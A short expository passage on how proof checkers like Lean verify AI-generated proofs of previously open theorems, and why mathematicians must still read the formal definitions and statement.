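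AI systems have since proved theorems that had long been open, so there was no existing solution to compare their proofs with. The strongest outside check in such cases is a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It isn't trained on examples, so it can't have picked up a language model's mistakes, and a rejected step gives the model evidence it didn't have before. However, it only confirms that the proof establishes the theorem as written in the formal language. If a definition is slightly wrong, the program will accept a valid proof of a different theorem, so a mathematician still has to read the definitions and the statement.
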